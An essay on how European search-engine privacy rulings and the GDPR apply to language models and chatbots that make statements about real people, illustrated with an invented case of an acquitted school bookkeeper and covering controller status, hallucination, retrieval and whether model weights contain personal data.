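# What Search Engine Privacy Law Implies for Language Models That Describe Real People

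## How search engines and language models produce statements about people

Search engine privacy law consists of the court rulings and regulators' decisions that make search engines answerable to the people who appear in their results. In Europe it dates from 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *Google Spain* that a person can sometimes require Google to remove a link from the results for their name. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, came into wide use at the end of 2022, and people also ask them about other people. A search engine responds to a name with a list of pages that somebody else wrote, while a language model responds with sentences that may never have existed before. European judges developed their rules for search results, and regulators now have to decide which of those rules also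 apply to generated sentences.

An invented case illustrates the difference. In March 2015 prosecutors charge Marta Keel, a primary school bookkeeper, with stealing from the school's accounts, and the local paper, the *Harbour Gazette*, reports the charge under her full name. In May 2016 a court acquits her. The *Gazette* does not report the acquittal. Its 2015 article stays online, and every sentence in it is true. Ten years later a landlord who is about to let her a flat wants to know who she is.

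### What the search engine does with the article

Most of the work happens long before the landlord types anything. A crawler is a program that requests a web page, saves a copy and follows the page's links to other pages. In 2015, one reaches the *Gazette*'s site and copies the article.

The engine then adds the article to its index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the pages where each word occurs, usually with the word's position on the page. The entry for "Keel" now includes the *Gazette* article, along with many pages about ships. The engine also stores details such as the page's address, its title and the date of the last crawl. A basic index like this records Marta Keel only as two strings of letters. Large engines keep separate databases of well-known people and places, but a school bookkeeper is unlikely to have an entry.

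When the landlord searches for "Marta Keel", the engine looks up the list of pages containing each word, keeps the pages on both lists and ranks them. Search companies keep their exact formulas secret, but some of the signals are known: whether the words are next to each other, whether they are in the title, and how many other sites link to the page. While a celebrity's name matches thousands of pages, Marta Keel's might match only six, including a school newsletter and the results of a ten-kilometre run. A newspaper with many incoming links will usually rank above the rest, so a short item in a local paper can remain for a decade the first thing a stranger learns about someone.

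Finally, the engine displays each result as a title, a snippet and a link. The landlord sees "School bookkeeper faces theft charge", a line or two of the article from around Marta Keel's name, and the *Gazette*'s web address. Engines sometimes shorten or reword a title, but the substance of what the landlord reads about her comes from the newspaper. The engine chose the pages, their order and the extract.

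So the landlord gets a false impression because no page about the acquittal exists for the crawler to find. The source of the problem is also easy to locate, since it is one page at one address that appears in searches for one name. A search company can leave that page out of the results for "Marta Keel" while the article stays online and other searches still find it. Lawyers call this remedy delisting.

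### What a language model does with the same article

The developer of a language model also begins with crawled pages. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* explains that developers combine public collections of scraped text, such as Common Crawl, with material from their own scrapers, and mostly keep the exact mixture secret. Common Crawl made up 60% of the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, according to *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023). The *Gazette* article could easily be in such a collection, perhaps several times if other sites copied it. Conversations with chatbots can also end up in later training data, so gossip about Marta Keel that a neighbour once typed into a chatbot may be there too.

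Software first cuts all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large formula, and the numbers inside it, called model weights, start out random. During training, at each position in the text, the formula uses the preceding tokens to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the formula gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many repetitions, the formula becomes good at continuing almost any passage. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which turns it from a text predictor into a system that responds to questions.

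Training on the *Gazette* article therefore makes small changes to billions of numbers, which every other document in the collection also changes. The model contains no separate entry for the article or for Marta Keel. Researchers can sometimes get a finished model to output passages of its training text word for word, which is why lawyers disagree about whether the weights hold personal data. Google's lawyer described the technology to judges in much the same way at a Court of Justice hearing that Eunseo Hong covered for Courthouse News. He said that a language model "constructs text probabilistically" and does not retrieve stored passages. When a judge pressed him, he accepted that such systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text.

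Suppose the landlord asks a chatbot who Marta Keel is, and the answer so far reads "Marta Keel, a former school bookkeeper, stood trial for theft and". The formula gives every possible next token a probability. It might give 0.5 to "received", because reports of trials often go on to describe a punishment, and 0.1 to "won", with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. (These numbers are made up; real ones depend on the model.) The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. If it picks "received", a fine or a prison term will probably follow. In about one conversation in ten it picks "won", and the answer goes on to describe an acquittal. That answer would happen to be true, although nothing in the training text about Marta Keel supports it.

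The model could have produced what the landlord reads in several ways. It may repeat the *Gazette*, more or less in its own words. Ruschemeier notes in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, a survey of the legal problems, that this kind of memorisation is most common where the training data contains duplicates, and that larger models retain more than smaller ones. A single item in a local paper is therefore less likely to be memorised unless other sites copied it. The model may instead blend sources, and give Marta Keel the conviction of a different bookkeeper or the career of a dentist with the same name. Or it may supply a detail that no source contains. Researchers call this hallucination, and it can happen even when the training data contains no errors. Ruschemeier adds that a model's output can concern people who never appeared in the training data; a search engine would have had no page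 to show about them.

On 1 April 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, the same question about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The two answers differed, and both contained errors, including about which works the professor had written and the date of death. EU data protection law covers only living people, so the professor's family could not have relied on it, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this sort. But the answers vary because of how the software picks tokens, and this makes a complaint harder to document. Marta Keel can show a regulator a printout of search results, but if she prints a chatbot's answer, the next person to ask may get a different one.

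### Chatbots that search first and summaries above the results

Few people now use a search engine or a language model in these pure forms. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and Google connected Gemini to its own. The technique that joins the two is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model fetches documents before it answers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*).

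A copyright case before the Court of Justice of the European Union has produced an official description of Google's chatbot, Gemini. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news portals, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in the case, *Like Company v Google Ireland*, on 3 November 2026. The opinion advises the judges but does not bind them, and they have not yet ruled. In its introduction, Szpunar describes asking chatbots for presentations of what is on the web as "now routine" for internet users (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Gemini runs on large language models that use RAG, also called grounding, to gather information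 from the web in real time and so to make answers more accurate and reliable. For questions about current events, it usually fetches press articles.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) includes the Hungarian court's account of how Gemini gets its content. According to that account, Gemini breaks texts down into tokens and has no fixed database of its own from which to pull content. It collects data through Google Search's database and often suggests that the user search there afterwards. When it quotes a longer passage, it highlights the source so that the user can click through. The summary also likens training to "string searching", which is a mistake. String searching looks for an exact sequence of characters in a stored text, much like looking up "Marta Keel" in an index, whereas training adjusts a model's weights.

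The system turns the landlord's question into one or more searches, retrieves a set of pages, and adds their text to the language model's input along with the question. The model still generates its answer one token at a time, but the *Gazette* article in its input makes words from that article far more probable. The software usually adds links to the pages. The landlord could also get an AI summary without opening a chatbot, since those at the top of results pages, such as Google's AI Overviews, work in a broadly similar way. A search for "Marta Keel" could produce a short paragraph describing a school bookkeeper who faced theft charges in 2015, above the usual list of links.

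Several commentators on the Hungarian case stress how different this process is from training. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, points out that systems generally do not learn from the data they retrieve. *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, goes further, arguing that an answer may summarize the live web, drawing on it much as a search engine would, and have no connection to the training data. In Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, Paul Keller finds it almost certain that the chatbot in the dispute searched Google's index and wrote from what it found. Szpunar sees no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but presumes that the chatbot used them to answer questions.

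In July 2023 one of Like Company's portals reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, still hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini, which was called Bard until early 2024, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports from the opinion that the summary described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres. This is one answer from an early version of the product, so it does not show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a model can fetch the right page and still add details that are not in it. Zhang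 and colleagues note that AI search engines in general can cite the wrong source or draw a false conclusion from the right one.

Google told the Hungarian court that most of the summary was "simply a product of 'hallucination'" and so could not have copied the article. That is a sensible defence in a copyright case, but under data protection law it would amount to conceding that the service had published false statements about a living man. The two bodies of law also treat facts differently. In Szpunar's view, the press publishers' right protects the form of an article but not its facts, so a chatbot that recounts only the facts is unlikely to infringe it. Marta Keel's problem, though, is the fact of the charge itself, however a chatbot words it. The opinion is therefore a good source on how Gemini works but a poor guide to what its provider owes the people it describes.

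Retrieval combines the weaknesses of both older systems. If the index contains the charge but not the acquittal, the material the model writes from will have the same gap, and the model may then turn "faces a charge" into "stole". A link would at least have taken the landlord to a dated article with the word "charge" in the headline, whereas a summary can omit both the date and that word.

### What the law gives her

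Marta Keel would turn to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the Court interpreted in *Google Spain*, and kept most of the directive's basic ideas.

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, which includes the *Gazette*'s report. It applies to the processing of such data, which covers almost anything one can do with it, including collecting it, storing it, organizing it and showing it to someone. Ruschemeier concludes that where personal data is involved, the GDPR may apply to every stage of an AI model's life, from gathering the training text to training on it and using the finished model.

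Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. A controller needs a legal basis to process the data. Companies that copy web pages about strangers cannot realistically ask everyone for consent, so they tend to rely on their "legitimate interests", a basis that holds only if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override them. Privacy International considers this the only basis that could cover the training of language models, and doubts that indiscriminate scraping meets the test. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, politics or sexuality, and a separate article restricts data on criminal convictions and offences, such as a theft charge.

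The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it serves. The purpose matters because the *Gazette* article is an accurate record of what happened in March 2015 but a badly misleading answer to a landlord who wants to know whether Marta Keel is a thief.

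She also has rights that she can use herself, by writing to the controller:

- Access (Article 15) entitles her to learn what data the controller holds about her, where it came from and who received it.
- Rectification (Article 16) lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if need be by adding a statement of her own.
- Erasure (Article 17) lets her have data deleted on any of six grounds, for instance that the controller no longer needs it. There are exceptions, and the one that matters most for search engines and newspapers protects freedom of expression and information.
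- Objection (Article 21) lets her oppose processing that rests on legitimate interests, for reasons to do with her particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh hers, or needs the data for a legal claim.

Objection may suit her best, because it does not require the data to be false. She would have trouble showing that the *Gazette* got anything wrong, but she can explain how the first search result for her name affects her when she looks for a flat. The controller normally has one month to respond to any of these requests, and can take two more months if a request is complex.

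If the controller refuses or ignores her, she can go to court or complain to a data protection authority, the public body that enforces this law in each country, such as Italy's Garante or Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Authorities can investigate, order a company to change what it does, and impose fines.

Ruschemeier points out that this whole scheme assumes someone can identify the individual processing steps and pieces of data, so that people can keep control of their own information. A search engine more or less satisfies this assumption, because Marta Keel can name the page and the search that brings it up. A language model is trained on more text than anyone could review by hand, so its developer may be unable to tell her whether the *Gazette* article was in the training data, let alone how it affected the weights.

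Canada has a comparable federal law for businesses, PIPEDA (short for the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act). It requires them, among other things, to keep personal information accurate, give people access to it and correct it. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who oversees the law, has applied it to both Google Search and ChatGPT.

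## Whether search engines and model providers are data controllers

Marta Keel can use her rights only against a data controller, so she first has to know who that is. The GDPR defines a controller as whoever determines the "purposes and means" of the processing, alone or with others, a definition taken almost word for word from the 1995 directive. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor, and has far fewer duties to the people concerned. The *Harbour Gazette* is plainly the controller of its own articles. Whether a search engine was also a controller for the articles in its index remained an open question in EU law until 2014.

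### The auction notices in La Vanguardia

On 19 January and 9 March 1998, *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper widely read in Catalonia, printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts. The notices named the owner, Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put those issues online, and anyone who searched for his name on Google could then find the notices.

In November 2009 he complained to the newspaper, which refused to erase anything because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the notices. In February 2010 he wrote to Google Spain, which forwarded his request to its parent, Google Inc., in California. The next month he complained about all three companies to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. He argued that the debt proceedings had ended years before and that nobody now had any reason to read about them, not that the notices were false.

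The AEPD rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published lawfully and to attract as many bidders as possible, but upheld the complaint against the two Google companies. The companies challenged the decision in the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's national high court, which referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

The CJEU answered these questions on 13 May 2014 in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). It held that a search engine operator may be required to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. Because the notices about Costeja González were sensitive for his private life and had first appeared sixteen years earlier, he could have the links removed unless the Spanish court found a particular public interest in keeping them in the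 results for his name.

### How the Court reached the word "controller"

Google argued that it did not process personal data, because its software treats every page alike and does not separate information about people from the rest. The judges disagreed, because a search engine performs operations that the directive lists as processing. Its crawler collects data, its indexing programs record and organise it, its servers store it, and its results page makes it available. It did not matter that the engine handles other information in the same way, or that newspapers had already published the data and Google left it unaltered. The judges reasoned that exempting published data would leave anything that had appeared in the media largely outside the law.

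Google argued in the alternative that it was not a controller because it had no knowledge of the personal data and no control over it. The court rejected this argument. The operator decides the purposes and means of its own searching and indexing, so it is the controller of that processing. The definition is broad in order to give people "effective and complete protection", and excluding operators because they do not control other people's web pages would defeat that aim. Publishers can tell search engines not to index a page, for example with a "noindex" code, but a publisher that doesn't do so does not take over the operator's responsibility. At most, the publisher and the operator would jointly determine the means of processing.

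The judges then explained why the newspaper's responsibility was not enough. Before search engines, a stranger would have had to go through the newspaper's archive to find the notices. A search for a person's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of scattered pages that would otherwise be very hard or impossible to connect, and the user can build a profile of the person from it. In the Court's view, this is a separate interference with privacy, added to that of the original publication, and it can be the more serious of the two.

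Under the test, a company that decides why and how it processes personal data is a controller, whether or not its service profiles anyone. The judges cared because of the profile, which is also why sending Costeja González back to the newspaper would not have solved his problem.

### The Advocate General's objection

Eleven months earlier, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen had advised the Court to decide the other way. Jääskinen (2013), in *Opinion of Advocate General Jääskinen*, agreed that a search engine processes personal data, which he thought needed little discussion, but denied that this made the operator a controller of the data on other people's pages.

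Jääskinen's main worry was how far the definition of a controller would reach. He imagined a law professor who downloads the Court's judgments, which are full of names, to a laptop. The professor decides why and how to do it, so on a literal reading the professor is a controller, and perhaps so is anyone who reads the news on a tablet for work. The legislature had adopted the directive in 1995, when the first rudimentary search engines were only just appearing. Jääskinen therefore proposed a narrower test, under which a controller must be aware that it is handling some defined category of personal data and intend to process it as personal data. He argued that a search company knows only that some pages are statistically likely to mention people, and compared it to a telephone company, which is not the controller of what its customers say.

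He also thought the operator could not perform a controller's duties, since it cannot correct a newspaper's page. The law also prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, and an engine that indexes the whole web will inevitably process information about people's illnesses or religion. If Google were a controller, he wrote, its service would automatically become illegal, a conclusion he called absurd. He would have held the operator responsible only in narrow cases, such as when it ignored a publisher's exclusion codes or refused a website's request to update an old copy.

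Jääskinen and the judges were to some extent answering different questions. He asked who controls the data on *La Vanguardia*'s page, which is the newspaper, while they asked who controls the crawling, indexing and display, which can only be Google. I find the judges' reading more natural, since the definition depends on who makes the decisions and does not mention awareness. But they never said how their reading applies to the law professor, and they did not deal directly with Jääskinen's point about sensitive data. They said only that an operator must comply "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase that later cases used to limit search engines' duties.

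### Which Google company

Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States and Google Spain sold advertising in Madrid, so it was unclear which company Costeja González should have written to. The directive applied to processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state. On this point the Court agreed with Jääskinen that Google Spain's advertising sales were enough to bring the search engine under Spanish law, because the advertising pays for the search engine, the search engine gives the advertising its audience, and the ads appear on the same page as the search results.

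The AEPD took this to mean that Google Spain had to deal with removal requests. On 14 March 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court annulled agency decisions based on that reading. According to *Right to be forgotten requests in Spain shall be directed to Google*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court held that the link between the two companies only made EU law applicable. Google Inc. alone decided the purposes and means of indexing, so it alone was the controller, and people had to send their requests to it.

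The same distinction matters for AI companies, many of which are American and have European offices. A local sales office can make a company subject to EU law without being the body that must answer Marta Keel. If the office's staff do not decide how the model is trained or what the chatbot may say, she has to find out who does.

### Companies that train models and run chatbots

A developer that trains a model on web pages carries out most of the operations the judges listed in 2014. It collects text, often with its own crawler, then stores, filters and organises it for training. It chooses the sources, decides what to leave out, and sets the purpose, which is to build a model it can use or sell. It may well argue, as Google did unsuccessfully, that it copies text in bulk without knowing whom the text describes.

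By the reasoning of *Google Spain*, the developer is a controller for the text it trains on. If it takes that text from a public collection such as Common Crawl, the organisation behind the collection is responsible for its own copying and the developer for what it does afterwards, just as *La Vanguardia* and Google were each responsible for their own part. The developer is still responsible even if the *Harbour Gazette* never blocked its crawler.

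The reasoning is weaker once training is over. In 2014 nobody disputed that a search index contains personal data, but whether model weights do is disputed. If they do not, merely storing or copying a finished model does not legally count as processing personal data, so nobody is a controller for those activities.

A company that runs a chatbot for the public, often the developer itself, also decides whether the chatbot answers questions about private individuals, whether it searches the web first, which output filters apply and how long to keep conversations. When the system retrieves web pages, the company does very nearly what Google did in *Google Spain*. It finds pages about Marta Keel, selects among them and presents the result to the landlord.

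Even Jääskinen's opinion is not much help to a model provider that denies being a controller. He reasoned partly from the premise that a search engine "in its basic form" does not create new content but indicates where existing content is, whereas a chatbot writes its own sentences. The provider could still borrow his test of awareness and say it does not know what its system will tell a landlord about a school bookkeeper. But the Court did not accept that test for links, and there is less reason to accept it for text that the provider's own system composes.

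The Court's remarks about profiles also apply to chatbots, though somewhat differently, because the landlord has to put a profile together from a results page but gets a finished one from a chatbot. However, the judges were describing an overview of information that can be found on the internet, so the comparison with a search engine fails if the chatbot adds a conviction that appears on no web page. This changes what kind of harm the company has done and which duty it has breached, but it does not make anybody else the controller. Serdaroglu (2025), in *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*, a master's thesis on the right to be forgotten, also takes the case law on search engines as the reference point for models, but warns that their probabilistic answers make that right harder to apply.

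### Russmedia and content that somebody else supplied

A company may argue that the content is not really its own, because the user asked the question and the facts came from the web. A recent judgment about an online marketplace makes that argument harder to defend.

On 1 August 2018 somebody anonymously placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, took it down less than an hour after she asked, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A higher court then found for the company, which it regarded as a mere host. On a further appeal, the Cluj Court of Appeal asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

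The Court, again sitting as a Grand Chamber, ruled on 2 December 2025 that the marketplace was a controller of the woman's data, jointly with the unknown advertiser. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) summarises the reasons. Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, reproduce, modify, translate and pass on the advertisements, and to remove them without giving a valid reason, so it was publishing them at least partly for its own commercial purposes. It also helped to determine the means of processing by providing the site, choosing the headings, setting how and for how long advertisements appeared, and letting people post anonymously. Russmedia obviously had no part in the advertiser's aim of harming the woman, but it was still a controller. An operator also cannot avoid that status on the ground that it did not determine the content.

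Lorna Woods, a law professor, writes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that the judges departed from their Advocate General's advice but built on earlier case law. One earlier case is *Fashion ID* (2019), in which a clothing retailer put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The Court held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. Woods adds that joint controllers need not make decisions together or bear equal responsibility. She finds it unclear how many of Russmedia's features a service must share for the ruling to apply, though the Court seems to list them as alternatives, and she notes that many other sites have similarly broad terms.

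Others disagree about how far the ruling goes, and Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) describes it as open to a broad or a narrow reading. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) has taken a middle position. It considers that the ruling can cover social media companies that spread personal content in their own interest, which it says they usually do when they rank posts to suit their own business. But its *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) limits the ruling's duties to platforms where users can publish content themselves.

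On that view, an ordinary chatbot is outside *Russmedia*, because the landlord publishes nothing when he asks about Marta Keel. The judgment still weakens the reply that the content came from elsewhere. If a marketplace is a controller for an advertisement that a stranger wrote, a company whose own software wrote the paragraph can hardly be in a better position. Several AI services do let users create chatbots that speak as a real person and share them with the public. These services closely resemble publi24.ro, with the user in the advertiser's place and the company setting the terms, the categories and the ranking.

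The duties of a controller may matter more than whether a company is one. The Court required Russmedia to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, Russmedia had to refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. A search engine has no such duty for the pages it indexes. If judges ever treat a chatbot like Russmedia's marketplace, its operator might have to check what the chatbot says about a person's health or sex life before anyone reads it. Woods notes that the Court counts such claims as sensitive data even when they are false.

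### Businesses, open weights and the person who types the name

Many people meet a language model through another company's product. Suppose a letting agency builds a tool that sends the names of prospective tenants to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, and shows its staff a short report on each applicant. Although the agency had no part in training the model, it is a controller for those look-ups, including the report on Marta Keel, because it chose to look people up and uses the reports to decide who gets a flat.

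The model provider's role in this arrangement depends partly on its terms. If it handles the names only on the agency's instructions, it looks like a processor. If it also keeps them to improve its own products, it is a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose. In either case, it remains the controller for the training, which it carried out before the agency became a customer.

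It is difficult to decide who is responsible for the sentence that says she stole from a school. The agency caused the model to produce it, but only the provider could have shaped the weights that generated it. One could divide the processing into stages, as in *Fashion ID*, with the agency responsible for the question and its use of the answer, and the provider for the training. That division does not settle who is responsible for the generation itself, which depends on both companies' decisions. *Russmedia* gives some support for holding them jointly responsible, since the provider sets the parameters within which every customer's tool operates. A provider could object that setting parameters was only part of the case against Russmedia, which also exploited the advertisements for itself. I think the objection is fair where the provider keeps nothing and does only what the agency asks.

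Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Such a developer is still a controller for the text it trained on. But it doesn't see the questions people ask their copies, and it cannot add an output filter to those copies or recall them. Whoever runs a copy as a service decides what it is for, and is the natural controller of its answers. Jääskinen's point about duties that a company cannot perform again has some force here, and the Court's reference to an operator's powers and capabilities allows for it.

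*Russmedia* supports an argument in the other direction. The Court was concerned that the woman would lose control of her data once others had copied the online advertisement, and it required the marketplace to take measures against copying. A company that publishes model weights allows unlimited copying from the start, so the same concern would apply, but only if weights can contain personal data.

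The landlord who typed the name may also be a controller. In 2013 Jääskinen quoted the Article 29 Working Party, then the advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, as saying that users of a search engine could strictly speaking be controllers too. He thought this showed that reading the law literally was irrational. The GDPR deals with much of the problem by exempting purely personal or household activity, so a neighbour who looks up Marta Keel out of curiosity has no obligations to her under it. The exemption doesn't cover letting a flat for money, so a landlord who saves the chatbot's answer in a file on applicants is probably a controller of that file, and she could ask him for a copy.

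The user's typing of a prompt does not relieve the chatbot company of responsibility, because somebody has to type the name into a search engine too, and the Court still held Google responsible for what appeared. The company's argument is strongest when a user sets out to produce a falsehood, for instance by instructing a chatbot to write that Marta Keel is a thief and then posting the text under a made-up name. That user is a controller for the post. It is harder to say whether the company shares responsibility for writing the text. The Romanian advertiser also meant to do harm, and the marketplace was still liable, but the marketplace had published the lie on its own site and the chatbot company had not.

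## Whether a model, or a false statement it makes, is personal data

In *Google Spain*, nobody disputed that Google's index contained personal data, and the judges had no reason to consider invented statements because a search engine shows sentences that other people wrote. Language models raise both issues. Their weights may or may not contain personal data about Marta Keel, and a theft conviction that a chatbot makes up for her may or may not be personal data. Resolving one issue does not settle the other, because a model with nothing about her in its weights can still generate a false sentence that names her.

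### Hamburg's argument that the weights contain none

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, gives the clearest denial that a model is personal data. The paper distinguishes the model from the chatbot, which also has a user interface, filters and often a search tool, and its conclusion concerns only the model.

It then describes what a model stores after training. Software cuts the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model holds no entry for Mia Müller, only numerical weights that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The authority regards these weights as linguistic patterns, not as information about a woman of that name. It rejects a comparison with encryption because no key can turn the weights back into the training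 text. It also cites its Danish counterpart, which likens a model to a statistical report containing only aggregate results.

The Court of Justice had found personal data in IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings that record people's advertising preferences. According to the authority, each of these serves to link information to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. It argues that tokens and the numerical relations between them have no such function, so they do not "relate to" anybody, however skilful an attacker might be.

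The authority's fallback argument relies on the Court's rule that a means of identification counts only if it is legal and does not take disproportionate effort. The authority accepts that researchers have made models reproduce training text, but points out that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and that an attacker needs expertise, time and a copy of the training data to rule this out. One research team had put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars, but the authority replies that this paid for 25 million queries, not for the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany, in which case it would not be a legal means of identification.

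The argument from fragments is the weakest part of this. The *Gazette*'s own file is also made of pieces that mean nothing alone, namely letters, and their order makes it information about Marta Keel. The relevant question is whether the trained weights can put the pieces in that order when somebody types her name, and cutting text into tokens has no bearing on that. The authority mentions an experiment in which Anthropic researchers adjusted a model component tied to the Golden Gate Bridge until the chatbot talked about nothing else. It takes this as a sign that nobody can safely adjust single parts of a model. But the experiment also shows that researchers can find a component for one named thing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only general patterns remain.

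Another German authority took a different view within months. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority wrote in October 2024 that numbers encoding data may identify a person, and that providers must therefore assess whether third parties could receive personal data as output.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

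In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. It wanted a common answer from the EDPB, which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

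The Board reads the phrase "any information" broadly. Information can relate to a person even if a machine has encoded it so that nobody can see the connection. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a different mathematical form, and people may still be able to extract it. Whether they can depends on the model, so authorities must decide case by case.

For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

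- that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that somebody obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get data out of a model, taking into account cost, time, the available technology and how that technology is developing. A model that was safe in 2024 may therefore stop being safe without any change to its weights. A public model must also withstand a wider range of attempts than a model that only a company's employees can use, since nobody knows who will try or how.

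The company has to supply the evidence. The Board says an authority might examine which sources the developer excluded, whether it filtered out names, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Output filters count for less because they make it harder to extract data by questioning the model but do nothing against someone with direct access to the weights. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

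This reverses the burden of proof, since Hamburg doubts that anyone has proved that weights hold personal data, while the Board requires the developer to prove that they do not. The likelihood must also be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer cannot rely on Marta Keel's obscurity if an easy question brings up a well-known politician's birthplace. The politician's birthplace shows that the model is not anonymous, but it does not show that the weights hold anything about Keel, whose own rights cover only data about her.

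The Board says that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. It leaves open whether this covers an ordinary chatbot. A provider would argue that it designed a general assistant that happens to answer such questions, but that is hard to defend if it advertises the chatbot as a way to look people up.

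### Data that identifies people only for some holders

Neither authority could draw on *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had handled the collapse of Banco Popular and invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received more than 23,000 comments, according to the lawyer Cédric Burton's *Rethinking Personal Data* (2025). The agency gave each comment a code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte without the names or the key that matched codes to names. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, that the agency had not told them about Deloitte.

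Lawyers call such data pseudonymised, since whoever holds the key can put the names back. The Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymisation may prevent anyone but the original controller from identifying the people concerned. The Court thus disagreed with data protection authorities, which had long treated such data as personal in everyone's hands. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte. The SRB still had to name Deloitte, because that duty arises when a controller collects the data.

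According to the full judgment, on the legal database Lexploria, data that is impersonal in itself can become personal when a controller makes it available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone. It is then personal data for them and, indirectly, for the controller. The Court took this rule from a case about vehicle identification numbers. The rule points against AI companies, although the judgment seems at first to favour them because an engineer cannot recognise anyone in a list of billions of numbers.

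A landlord with a chat window and the name "Marta Keel" is in much the same position as a mechanic with a vehicle register, provided the weights yield something about her. The law firm VISCHER had reached a similar view before the judgment. In VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), whether a model contains personal data depends on the perspective of, among others, the people who write the prompts. On this reading a developer that offers its model to the public cannot rely on its own inability to read the weights. A company that uses a copy only to sort invoices, and lets nobody ask it anything else, may be in Deloitte's position. (EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, contrasts the ruling in EDRi's *When data relate to us* with a European Commission proposal to define personal data by each controller's own technical ability to identify people.)

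The judgment was about whether people are identifiable, so it does not directly contradict Hamburg's argument that weights do not relate to anyone. But the judges repeated that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, and they stressed the word "or", so content alone can be enough. Hamburg had looked mainly at the purpose of identifiers. If some pattern in the weights amounts to "Marta Keel faced a theft charge", its content concerns her whatever the developer wanted it for.

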